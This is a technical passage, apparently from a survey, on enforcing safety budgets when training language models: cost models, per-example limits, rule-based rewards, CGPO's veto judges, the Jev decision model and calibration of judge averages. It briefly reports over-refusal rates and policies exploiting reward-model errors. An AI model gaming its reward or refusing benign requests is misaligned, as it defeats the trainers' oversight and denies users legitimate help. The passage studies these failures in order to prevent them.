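In another test, the researchers trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 held-out examples. The classifier was right on 970. The cost model correctly classified all 534 unsafe answers but only 44 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. This is surprising because Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies of 84.5% to 95.6% for their cost models. The cost model may have ranked answers well but given them scores that were too high overall for the cut-off at zero. Comparing the two models' AUROCs would help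 show whether the cut-off was misplaced or the cost model could not recognise safe answers.

Results on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 benign prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, point to the same problem. People counted 221 correct answers to benign prompts and 179 correct refusals of harmful ones among the Safe RLHF policy's responses. The counts were 225 and 187 based on the CS-RLHF cost model's labels, but 18 and 14 based on the Safe RLHF cost model's labels. The Safe RLHF cost model apparently labeled most refusals unsafe too, possibly because refusals name the crime or because all its scores were too high.

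The researchers combined the two success rates into a score, with a weight of 0.7 on benign prompts. The score was 0.91 when their cost model evaluated the answers, 0.89 when people did and 0.07 when Safe RLHF's cost model did. On the CS-RLHF policy's answers, the scores were 0.96, 0.92 and 0.32. The aim is to match people, so a higher score isn't better. The CS-RLHF cost model counted 16 more of its own policy's answers to benign prompts as correct than people did.

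### Results for the trained policy

A better scorer should also produce a better policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested this by changing the cost model and the training objective separately. Its own objective has a fixed weight on the cost, which applies only when the average is over the limit. People judged the answers to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks:

| Cost model | Weight on the cost | Safe | Safe and helpful |
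|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, only over the limit | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed, only over the limit | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 14 percentage points. In earlier experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, classifiers did worse than cost models trained on comparisons. The new result doesn't overturn those findings, because the CS-RLHF cost model also differs in its base model and training data. The data included many jailbreaks, which probably helped on a jailbreak test regardless of the loss function.

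People also compared answers to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the CS-RLHF policy beat Safe RLHF's 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Against SACPO, which trains the policy directly on preference data in stages, CS-RLHF won 60% of the time on helpfulness but only 52% on harmlessness, and the two gave almost the same number of safe answers, 919 and 922. So labels did not give a clear safety advantage over the best rival trained on preferences.

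### Can comparisons overwhelm labels?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also argues that the Safe RLHF loss can push a safe answer's cost above zero. With K answers to a prompt there are N = K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, but an appendix counts only K labels. It fixes a very safe answer's cost at −0.9 and considers a second safe answer that people always rank as more harmful. The comparisons push the second answer's cost, C₂, up and the labels pull it down, until

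N σ(−0.9 − C₂) = K σ(C₂)

With five answers, N/K is 2 and C₂ settles at about 0.1, on the unsafe side.

The count of labels is wrong for the published method. The loss of Dai and colleagues has two label terms for every pair, one for each answer, so the number of labels grows as fast as the number of comparisons. The second answer then has N label terms, and the equation becomes σ(−0.9 − C₂) = σ(C₂). The solution is C₂ = −0.45 for any number of comparisons.

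Fixing the first cost at −0.9 also leaves needlessly little room for the other costs. Suppose three safe answers have a clear order from safest to least safe. Costs of −30, −20 and −10 satisfy every comparison and every label, with a total loss of about 0.0002. This works with either way of counting labels, so if the scorer can assign any costs, there is ultimately no reason for a safe answer to have a cost above zero.

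Training might stop before the costs have spread out this far. Start all three at 0, where each comparison pushes one cost up and the other down with a force of 0.5, and each label term pulls its answer down with the same force. After one step of size 0.1, the costs are:

| Answer, all labelled safe | Labels on every pair | One label per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Middle | −0.10 | −0.05 |
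| Least safe | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Early stopping or a penalty on large scores can leave a safe answer's cost above zero when each answer has one label, but neither can do so on its own with the published loss. If the highest cost among the safe answers is above zero, each label term pushes it down with a gradient of more than 0.5, while each comparison pushes it up with at most 0.5. In the example, the least safe answer's cost also drops below zero on the next step.

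The remaining possibility is limited capacity. A real cost model uses the same weights for every score, so learning that lock-picking instructions are unsafe may also raise the cost of a harmless answer about locks. This could well cause the keyword errors, but a classifier trained only on labels can make the same mistake.

A second appendix calculates a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2 for a safe answer scored −0.92 and an unsafe one scored 2.61, and concludes that the loss penalizes a correct ordering. But its formula puts the safe answer where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. With the answers in the correct positions, the loss is 0.44. A better reason to use labels is therefore that they are simple to collect and give a rate, rather than that comparisons corrupt them.

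### A limit for every training example

When a safety limit applies to an average over prompts, safe answers to easy prompts can offset unsafe answers to hard ones, even if the classifier is perfect. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead gives each training example its own limit. It uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of prompts and answers. The policy's probability of giving a standard refusal must be above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each benign prompt. Within these limits, the policy stays as close as possible to a helpful reference model.

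Suppose the policy must refuse harmful prompts with probability at least 0.80, and it refuses one with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.65. The average is 0.82, which meets the threshold, so a single multiplier on the average would not correct the second prompt. When each prompt has its own multiplier, the second prompt's multiplier rises and training concentrates on that prompt. The actual limits apply to the average log probability per token, and an added squared penalty on violations makes the method more reliable for neural networks.

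No learned scorer is needed during training, because the refusal probability comes from the policy itself. Safe RLHF's unified cost model only scores the finished policy's answers. GPT-5.1 compared answers to ordinary requests with those of the starting model:

| Limit | Harmful prompts refused | Scored harmless | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
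| Average, looser | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average, strictest | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Every example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Every example, relaxed | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |

At almost equal safety, limiting every example lowered the win rate by 5 points, compared with 8.8 for the strictest average limit. The per-example limit also helped most where the policy was worst. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the mean constraint value was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. The share of answers scored harmless was also higher and had a smaller spread, at 96% ± 2 compared with 78% ± 30 for the strictest average limit.

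The relaxed version lets an example exceed its limit by u, with a penalty proportional to u². The policy trained this way refused slightly more harmful prompts and had a higher win rate than the one trained with the looser average limit, but the cost model scored fewer of its answers as harmless. The two safety measures use different prompts, and the refusal count only checks for opening phrases such as "I cannot", so it is unclear which policy is safer.

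Trainers might also want to limit a guard classifier's score for each answer, but this would make false alarms more damaging. If the guard wrongly gives one harmless answer about poison a cost of 1, the average over 1,000 answers rises by only 0.001. If that answer had its own limit, its multiplier would keep rising until the policy changed the answer. Hounie and colleagues designed the relaxation partly to stop such outliers from getting ever larger multipliers. In reinforcement learning, the multipliers would also have to be attached to prompts rather than answers, because the policy keeps writing new answers.

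A model that meets every limit in training won't necessarily meet them on new prompts. When Hounie and colleagues trained on a 30,000-example Safe RLHF dataset, the probabilities changed on the training examples but hardly at all on held-out ones. They switched to about 12,000 examples from BeaverTails, keeping only those on which more than two annotators had all agreed. Their good results therefore come from clear cases of violence, financial crime and privacy violation, and may not extend to requests on which people disagree.

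## Judge models that answer a stated question

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who ranked answers about self-harm for OpenAI. Some preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A cost model or classifier trained on these rankings would learn the same preference, and correcting it often requires new labels.

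Trainers send a judge model each output with a question that states the rule in words. To stop rewarding the hotline number, they add a sentence to the question and can use the new rule the same day. They can also put a cost on behaviour that nobody has built a classifier for. For example, a trainer who dislikes refusals that lecture the user can ask the judge whether an output does this, without first collecting thousands of labelled lectures.

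Trainers still need labels to check that the judge applies the rule correctly, but far fewer. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers to tune their judge's prompts. For comparison, they trained a policy on human ratings of four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. When they cut these ratings to 518 answers, the resulting policy was slightly less safe and refused slightly more safe requests than the one trained with the judge.

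### Small questions combined into a reward

Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than on broad ones, such as how well it follows a long safety policy. They therefore split their policy into short propositions, each either true or false of an answer: it apologises briefly, it says it can't comply, it criticises the user, it provides some of what the user asked for. A language model grades the answer by replying "yes" or "no" to each proposition, and the method uses the probability of "yes".

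Rules then sort combinations of propositions into classes. In a simplified example where the policy should refuse a request, an ideal answer refuses without criticising the user, a less good answer refuses and criticises, and an unacceptable answer complies. If the grader assigns probabilities of 0.9 to refusing, 0.3 to criticising and 0.1 to complying, multiplying the relevant probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.57 for ideal, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.24 for less good and 0.10 for unacceptable. Scaled to sum to 1, these are 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11.

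The total reward is a weighted sum:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt, such as a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights so that the better answer in each pair scored at least 1 higher than the worse one where possible. The adjustment takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights.

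This is a weighted reward, not a constraint. Like the reward OpenAI later used for GPT-5, it has no budget. Its weights stay fixed while the policy changes, so a high helpfulness reward can outweigh unfavorable scores from the grader if the weights on those scores are too small.

OpenAI's researchers judged the answers of three policies without knowing which policy had written them:

| Data used in training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
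|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human ratings produced the safest policy, but the judge gave a better balance. Some of the over-refusal in the second row may come from the mix of examples rather than the annotators' views. In a first attempt, the policy trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the test set because the data had too few low-rated refusals. The researchers corrected the data before the comparison, but perhaps not completely.

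On the 518 labelled answers, four graders of increasing size were right 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% of the time, so the smallest did worse than a coin toss. Policies trained with the smaller graders were about as safe as the others but refused more safe requests, so measuring only harm would not have shown how bad the smaller graders were.

### Judges with a veto

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a method from Meta, uses judges as constraints. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) developed it in *The Perfect Blend* because reward models trained on preferences make mistakes that a policy can exploit. In one example, the problem was to simplify a product of fractions. The reward model gave 4.75 to an answer that dropped a minus sign and got 15, and 4.59 to one that correctly got −15.

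In another example, the task was to write a program that recognises perfect cubes. The reward model scored a program containing a garbled list of cubes above one that the researchers rated as high quality. But the program the researchers rated highly is also wrong, because it takes a square root where it needs a cube root and so rejects 27. Running the code on a few numbers would have exposed the errors in both programs, which is a good argument for checking outputs with a script when possible.

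CGPO uses both kinds of judge, and each task has its own selection:

- **Maths and code:** a script compares the final answer with the known one or runs the program through unit tests.
- **Following instructions:** a script checks more than 30 kinds of request, such as a set number of paragraphs.
- **General chat:** one language model detects needless refusals, and another compares factual claims with a correct answer included in its prompt.
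- **Harmful requests:** the guard classifier Llama Guard 2 looks for unsafe content.

The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer violates the constraints if it fails any of the judges for that task. In the main version of CGPO, each answer first receives a calibrated reward, σ(r − r₀), where r is the reward model's score and r₀ is its score for a reference answer to the same prompt. This is roughly the probability that the answer is better than the reference. If the answer violates a constraint, its reward becomes zero. Training then subtracts the average reward of the batch, so answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less probable. A batch of four invented answers shows the effect:

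| Answer | r − r₀ | Calibrated reward | Judges | Final reward | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.88 | Fail | 0 | −0.32 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | Pass | 0.73 | +0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | Pass | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| D | −3 | 0.05 | Pass | 0.05 | −0.27 |

Answer A has the highest score from the reward model, but that score can't make up for the violation. Training discourages answer D, which is poor but acceptable, almost as strongly as A. If every answer to a prompt fails, they all receive zero, so the policy learns nothing about which was the least harmful.

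Xu and colleagues tried two other ways to use the verdicts. CRRAFT fine-tunes the policy on the best answer that passes, and CODPO trains the policy to prefer the best passing answer to the worst failing one. All three methods also limit how far the policy can move from the starting model.

### Why CGPO has no multipliers

Xu and colleagues avoided multipliers because training them alongside the policy requires extensive tuning, which gets harder with many constraints. Multipliers would also suit CGPO poorly because the method requires every output to satisfy every constraint, which amounts to a budget of zero. The average violation can't fall below zero, so under the usual update rule a multiplier could rise but never fall.

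Like the gate in *Llama 2*, a veto does not let trainers set a particular rate of harm. Trainers also still have to choose some weights, because CGPO takes a weighted sum of the updates from the different tasks. The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the judges identify violations correctly.

### Results on Llama 3 70B

The experiments started from a Llama 3 70B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and some preference training. Each method then made 600 updates. MBPP and HumanEval are collections of short Python tasks, which the model attempted either with no worked examples in the prompt or with four:

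| Test | Starting model | PPO | CGPO, main version | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples | 51% | 0.2% | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| Safety violations | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| False refusals | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

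PPO's scores collapsed on coding tasks without examples but stayed close to CGPO's with four examples, so the policy could evidently still program. It may have stopped writing code in a form that the tests could run, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

The PPO run used one reward model for all tasks and no judges, so this comparison can't isolate what the judges contributed. Xu and colleagues isolated it in a second experiment by removing all the judges from the main version of CGPO and changing nothing else. After about 180 updates, scores on coding without examples fell much as they had under PPO. Maths scores still rose, but less than with judges.

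That is strong evidence for judges that run code or check a known answer. But the researchers reported this experiment only for maths and coding, so we can infer little from it about judges that read an answer and interpret a rule. The appendices describe the prompts and base models of the language-model judges but give no accuracy figures. Without a similar experiment or accuracy figures, it is hard to know how much the safety and refusal judges helped.

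The last two rows of the table are also less impressive than the coding results. All three versions of CGPO used the same judges and required zero violations, yet their violation rates ranged from 1% to 5% and their false refusal rates from 4% to 24%. The version with the fewest false refusals had the most violations. So the update method largely determined the balance between safety and usefulness, which trainers are supposed to control by setting a budget. These figures come from Meta's own classifiers on prompts designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

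The policy also learns from judges' errors. CGPO's maths script fails a correct solution if the final answer isn't in the required format. Xu and colleagues accept this because it teaches the policy to follow the format. A less desirable case would be a safety judge that wrongly fails answers about locks or poisons, which would teach the policy to avoid those subjects.

### Reading a probability from an open model

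CGPO's language-model judges calculate a probability for each verdict, but the method keeps only the more probable verdict. An answer given a 0.51 probability of violating the rule therefore counts the same as one given 0.99.

Trainers who want to use the probability itself could ask a language model to write one down. *General Decision Models* (2026) has a prompt that asks for a number between 0 and 1 with no explanation. But written numbers can be coarse. When *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) asked Llama 3 70B for a score between 0 and 1, the model mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers got finer scores by asking whether the answer followed a rule and using the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

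They also had to handle rules that were irrelevant to the answer, such as a rule on animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime. They used the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", both of which are small in their set-up when a rule is irrelevant. If the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is only 0.01, but rescaling them to add up to 1 would give "Yes" a misleading 0.67.

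*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) describes a more general readout that works with any number of options and needs no training. The prompt contains the material to judge and a numbered list of options, and the model's reply starts with "Best answer: [". The method then calculates the model's probability of continuing with "1]", "2]" and so on, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, as *ThinkSafe* does with "safe" and "unsafe". For a harm cost, option 1 could be that the answer gives actionable help with a harmful request, and option 2 that it doesn't.

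With the open model Qwen3.5-4B, this readout chose the right option on 81.4% of 231 public questions from JevBench, a general test of judge models. Fine-tuning the model with a small set of added weights raised this to 84.0%. The modest gain suggests that trainers can often start with an unmodified model.

The model may still favour an option for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) points out that a yes/no readout can include a preference for one of the two words. Numbered options avoid those words, but Li and Wagle acknowledge a slight sensitivity to the order of the list. Trainers could ask again with the order reversed and average the two results.

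### Decision models

A decision model is built to return such probabilities directly, without writing any text. The first to become widely known was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. Jev is trained to give calibrated probabilities, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Microsoft released a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1, within a month (Smith, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, 2026).

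Jev takes a text and a list of questions, and answers each question independently. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three types of question, and each would give a different kind of cost:

- **Yes/no:** Jev returns the probability that a statement is true, which suits a budget on a rate.
- **Score:** Jev spreads its probability over ordered levels and returns the weighted average. If the levels are no help (0), partial help (1) and full help (2), with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 1.1. This captures degrees of harm, but the average is no longer the share of harmful outputs.
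- **Choice:** Jev divides a total probability of 1 among a set of options.

A choice question works badly when several options are true. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) asked which of ten passages helped to answer whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older. The passage about each player was relevant, but three decision models gave Rubin's passage a probability above 0.90 and Sharapova's below 0.10. An output that is both hateful and a privacy violation could likewise get a low probability for one of the two. Separate yes/no questions avoid this because their probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

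For choice questions, Jev also returns a confidence value, which trainers shouldn't mistake for a cost. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula as (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of options. If Jev gives "safe" a probability of 0.95 and "harmful" 0.05, the confidence is 0.90, but the harm cost should be 0.05.

Han uses yes/no questions, with either Jev or Li and Wagle's readout as the scorer. The question about actionable help applies only to harmful requests. For benign requests, the questions are whether the response declines or deflects and whether it is useful. The reward for a benign request is 0.65 times the probability that the response is useful plus 0.35 times the probability that it isn't a refusal. The refusal probability also counts towards the over-refusal budget.

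None of Han's questions is about whether the request itself is harmful, because decision models flag too many benign requests and the policy could learn to refuse everything. The dataset already labels the harmful requests. The scorer also doesn't receive the images that accompany the requests, even though some attacks write the harmful instruction inside the picture. A policy that complies often repeats that instruction. In one run, 32 of 59 harmful responses to such attacks named the activity in their first sentences. The other 27 did not, so a text-only judge may sometimes have less information.

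### How well one question works

The best evidence that a judge can cover many kinds of cost comes from *Just Ask Jev*, in which Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks of bad behaviour by language models, including flattery, deception, privacy violations and answers to harmful requests. For 31 of the benchmarks, they could use the same yes/no question about whether the response showed a given behaviour, changing only a short description of the behaviour. The median AUROC on these 31 was 0.886. On 25 of these 31, Jev did better than simple classifiers based on words or length, although the word-based classifier had been trained on labels from the same benchmark.

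More specific questions raised the AUROC by only 0.006, which could be chance. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on finding the perfect wording. But every version of a question was about the same behaviour, so the test doesn't show that Jev would respond correctly if a trainer changed one clause of a detailed safety policy. That ability is a large part of the case for judges.

Giving a judge extra facts sometimes made more difference than changing the wording of its question. On a test of privacy violations, giving Jev the list of secrets the response was supposed to protect raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. A monitor in a deployed product would rarely have such a list, but trainers who write their own prompts often know the relevant facts. Access to the correct answer helps CGPO's factuality judge in the same way.

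Jev agreed with human labels on answers to harmful requests about as well as the benchmark's own judge did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.809 against 0.811, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, Jev's average probability often differed from the real rate of bad behaviour, so trainers would need to correct it before using it with a budget. TypeSafe also lists adversarial content among Jev's weaknesses, which is worrying in a scorer that a policy is trained to satisfy.

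### One answer, three costs

The form of the judgment can change the cost as much as the choice of judge. Suppose a policy responds to the request about igniting a pyrotechnic charge by naming a type of igniter that professionals use, but it leaves out the battery, wiring and current. A judge must say whether this is actionable help with a harmful request. Here are three invented results from the same model:

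| Form of judgment | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | "No" | 0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Written rationale, then a verdict | The igniter's data sheet lists the current it needs, so the name is enough to find the rest. "Yes" | 1 |

Suppose people would label 40% of answers like this one harmful. If the policy wrote only such answers, a budget of 0.10 would be met under the verdict and exceeded under the probability and the rationale. Only the probability gives the right average, because the verdict always rounds 40% down to zero. But the rationale may be right about this particular answer, since it takes account of a step that the quick judgments missed.

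Reasoning before answering can make a judge more accurate. When Li and Wagle let Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing first, its accuracy on JevBench rose from 81.4% to 94.8%, though the gain on questions about harm could be different. Trainers can still read a probability after the reasoning, but it will probably be close to 0 or 1 once the model has argued for one side.

A rationale also lets people check the judgment. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, requires its judge to cite the step where an unsafe action occurred and explain the verdict in one to three sentences. The judge can also answer "ambiguous", and anyone using it in training would have to assign a cost to that verdict. Jev gives no explanation, so a person who doubts its score of 0.40 has to reread the answer and judge it themselves.

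### The price of a judgment

Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, according to Willison. Karo (2026), in *What Is Jev?*, measured $0.000126 for a request with four questions (about 3,000 tokens), or $126 per million requests. Han's training runs have 80 steps with 32 responses each, so scoring all 2,560 responses in a run would cost about 32 cents at the same price per request. Li and Wagle put the cost of running a 4B open model at $0.046 per million tokens, almost the same as Jev.

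Judges that write text cost more. Guo and colleagues calculated that Jev was 63 times cheaper than the language-model judges of 19 benchmarks. The gap is smaller when the model is cheap and its replies are short. Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, estimated that 400,000 short queries would cost $4.20 with Jev and $13 with GPT-5 nano, if GPT-5 nano wrote 50 tokens per query. About $8 of that $13 pays for the output. If each reply included a 500-token rationale, the total would be about $85, or 20 times the price of Jev.

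## Does a scorer need the right average or only the right order?

Developers mostly test how well a scorer ranks outputs, but a budget also depends on the scorer's average.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a cheap judge to score the answers of five chat systems and took GPT-5's scores as the truth. The judge put pairs of systems in the right order 91% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals around its raw averages never contained the true average.

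When training has a cost budget, the scorer needs the right average because the algorithm uses the average score to set the weight on the cost. Without a budget, the right order is arguably enough, since the policy learns by comparing outputs for the same prompt, and trainers can choose a different weight if the scores are all too high or too low.

A scorer that does well on a calibration test can still have the wrong average when it is used for another task. Li and Wagle's readout of an open 4B model had an expected calibration error of only 0.057 on JevBench, but when Han used the same readout to detect refusals, its average was 0.16 too high.

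### Where the multiplier comes to rest

Let h be the real rate of harm or refusal according to reference labels, and ĥ the scorer's average on the same outputs. The mean bias is b = ĥ − h. Han proves that if the multiplier λ stops changing, it must be in one of three states, where d is the budget:

- **Interior:** λ is between zero and its cap, and h = d − b.
- **Inactive:** λ is zero, and h ≤ d − b.
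- **Saturated:** λ is at its cap, and h ≥ d − b.

The proof uses the update rule, which adds η(ĥ − d) to λ and then clips the result to the allowed range. Between the two ends of the range, λ stays fixed only if the step adds nothing, so ĥ = d. At zero, λ also stays fixed if the step is negative, so the condition is ĥ ≤ d. At the cap, λ also stays fixed if the step is positive, so the condition is ĥ ≥ d. Replacing ĥ with h + b gives the three conditions.

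With a budget of 0.10 and a constant bias, this means:

| Mean bias | Real rate that would meet the budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 or less | The budget means what it says |
| +0.04 | 0.06 or less | The budget is stricter than intended |
| +0.16 | −0.06 or less | No policy can meet it, so λ rises to its cap |
| −0.15 | 0.25 or less | λ stays at zero for any policy with a rate below 25% |

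The proof ignores sampling noise, and it doesn't show that training will reach a resting point. Only the scorer's bias at the final policy matters, so a scorer that is wrong early in training can still lead to the right rate if its average is correct by the end.

### A refusal budget that no policy could meet

The third row of the table describes what happened in Han's experiments. To meet the budget, the policy would have had to refuse −6% of benign requests, which is impossible.

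With the readout's average refusal score of 0.18, each step adds 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04 to the refusal multiplier, or 3.2 over a run of 80 steps. The multiplier reached between 1.5 and 3.0, although the reference judge classified only about 2% of answers as over-refusals. At that rate, it would have needed about 250 steps to reach its cap of 10, so it was still rising when the runs ended.

This also made the harm budget harder to meet. The reward for benign requests already penalises refusal with a weight of 0.35, and adding a multiplier of 2.8 raises that to 3.15, nine times as much. The extra penalty applies only to benign requests, but the same network answers harmful ones and probably began to refuse those less often too. In a test on a larger 8B policy that already met the budget, training with the uncorrected scores raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

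### Same order, different average

To test this directly, Han distorted Jev's probabilities without changing their order, so AUROC stayed the same. Raising the probabilities to the power 0.3 made them larger (0.20 became 0.62), and raising them to the power 3 made them smaller (0.20 became 0.008). Han used the distorted values in the penalty and the budget check, and the original values in the base reward.

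| Harm probability used | Mean on labelled outputs | Harm multiplier at the end | Harm on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.3 | 0.46 | 10.0 (cap) | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Power 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 12.2% |

The multipliers come from one run each, and the harm rates are averages over three runs. Each distortion led to the predicted state in all three runs.

Overestimating harm did little damage here, but the cap of 10 determined the result instead of the budget. Underestimating harm was worse, because the multiplier returned to zero and harm was no lower than the 11.0% average in runs without a budget. This failure would also be hard to notice, since trainers would see the same measured cost under the budget and multiplier of zero if the policy were safe.

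The distortions change the gaps between scores, which also affect the policy's updates, so the first row is harder to interpret. The changed gaps can't explain the last row, because a multiplier of zero removes the penalty.

### Correcting the average with an isotonic map

An isotonic map converts each score into an estimated rate without reversing the order of any two outputs. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) describes the usual way to fit one. The method sorts the labelled outputs by score and starts with each output's label as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the estimates never decrease.

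Here are five invented answers to benign requests, one of which is a refusal:

| Raw refusal score | Label | After one merge | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| **Average: 0.40** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.20** |

The map always preserves the average of the labels it was fitted on, which is the property a budget requires. In Han's experiments, fitting on 200 labels per question reduced the readout's bias to about 0.01 on held-out labelled outputs.

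Two hundred labelled outputs are few for isotonic regression. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that with fewer than about 2,000 cases, it overfits and does worse than Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers. However, they measured the error of individual probabilities, while a budget depends only on the average, which is easier to estimate. The average is still uncertain. If 21% of 200 labelled outputs are harmful, the labels alone leave a margin of error of nearly six percentage points.

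Temperature scaling, a common and simple correction, won't reliably fix the average. It divides the log-odds of every probability by one fitted number, which moves all the probabilities toward 0.5 or all of them away from it. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested it on six general-purpose language models that judged whether content was harmful, and it cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it never moves a probability across 0.5. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of harmless content, so its average on that content would be at least 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 at any temperature, although the real rate of harm is zero.

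### Why the labels should come from the whole run

A scorer's bias can change during training even if the scorer itself stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a judge that answers yes or no. If the judge catches a share q₁ of harmful outputs and correctly passes a share q₀ of harmless ones, its average is

ĥ = h q₁ + (1 − h)(1 − q₀)

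Take a judge that catches 70% of harmful outputs and correctly passes 90% of harmless ones:

| Real rate of harm | Judge's average | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | +0.08 |
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

The judge underestimates harm at the start of training and overestimates it once the policy is fairly safe. With a budget of 0.10, only a policy with no harmful outputs would pass. False alarms matter more as harm gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, so about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

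Han found a similar shift in the readout's harm scores. They were too low by 0.24 early in training, but the bias over the whole run was only −0.02, so a single average would have hidden the early error. The refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout. Because the harm bias shifted, Han fitted the maps on outputs from every stage of a training run without a budget, using only training prompts.

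Trainers could also solve Fiedler's formula for h, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

h = (ĥ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the third row of the table, this gives (0.13 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.05, the correct rate. The formula still works when the rate changes, provided q₀ and q₁ stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with isotonic calibration on judgments of which chatbot answer people would prefer. When the labelled sample had a rate of 30% and the real rate was about 51%, the isotonic estimate was off by 0.14, while the formula's bias was below 0.01. When the two rates matched, the isotonic estimate was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with the formula's 0.032.

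q₀ and q₁ can change too. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, one judge's value of q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. A policy late in training is in effect a different model from the one at the start, so neither correction removes the need for fresh labels.

Han checked the isotonic maps on every output of one budgeted run. From step 20 on, the corrected averages stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates. The labelled harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%, well below the budget of 10%. The corrected average was therefore at most about 0.06, also below the budget, so the harm multiplier was still falling when the run ended. Harm might have risen again in a longer run.

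### Why the base reward keeps the raw scores

In the invented refusal example, the last three answers had different raw scores but the same final estimate. If they were answers to one prompt and their reward depended only on that estimate, GRPO couldn't tell which was best. Han therefore leaves the raw probability p in the base reward and uses the corrected value c(p) in the penalty and the budget check. For a harmful request, the reward becomes

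r = (1 − p) − λ c(p)

The raw term still separates outputs that the map has tied.

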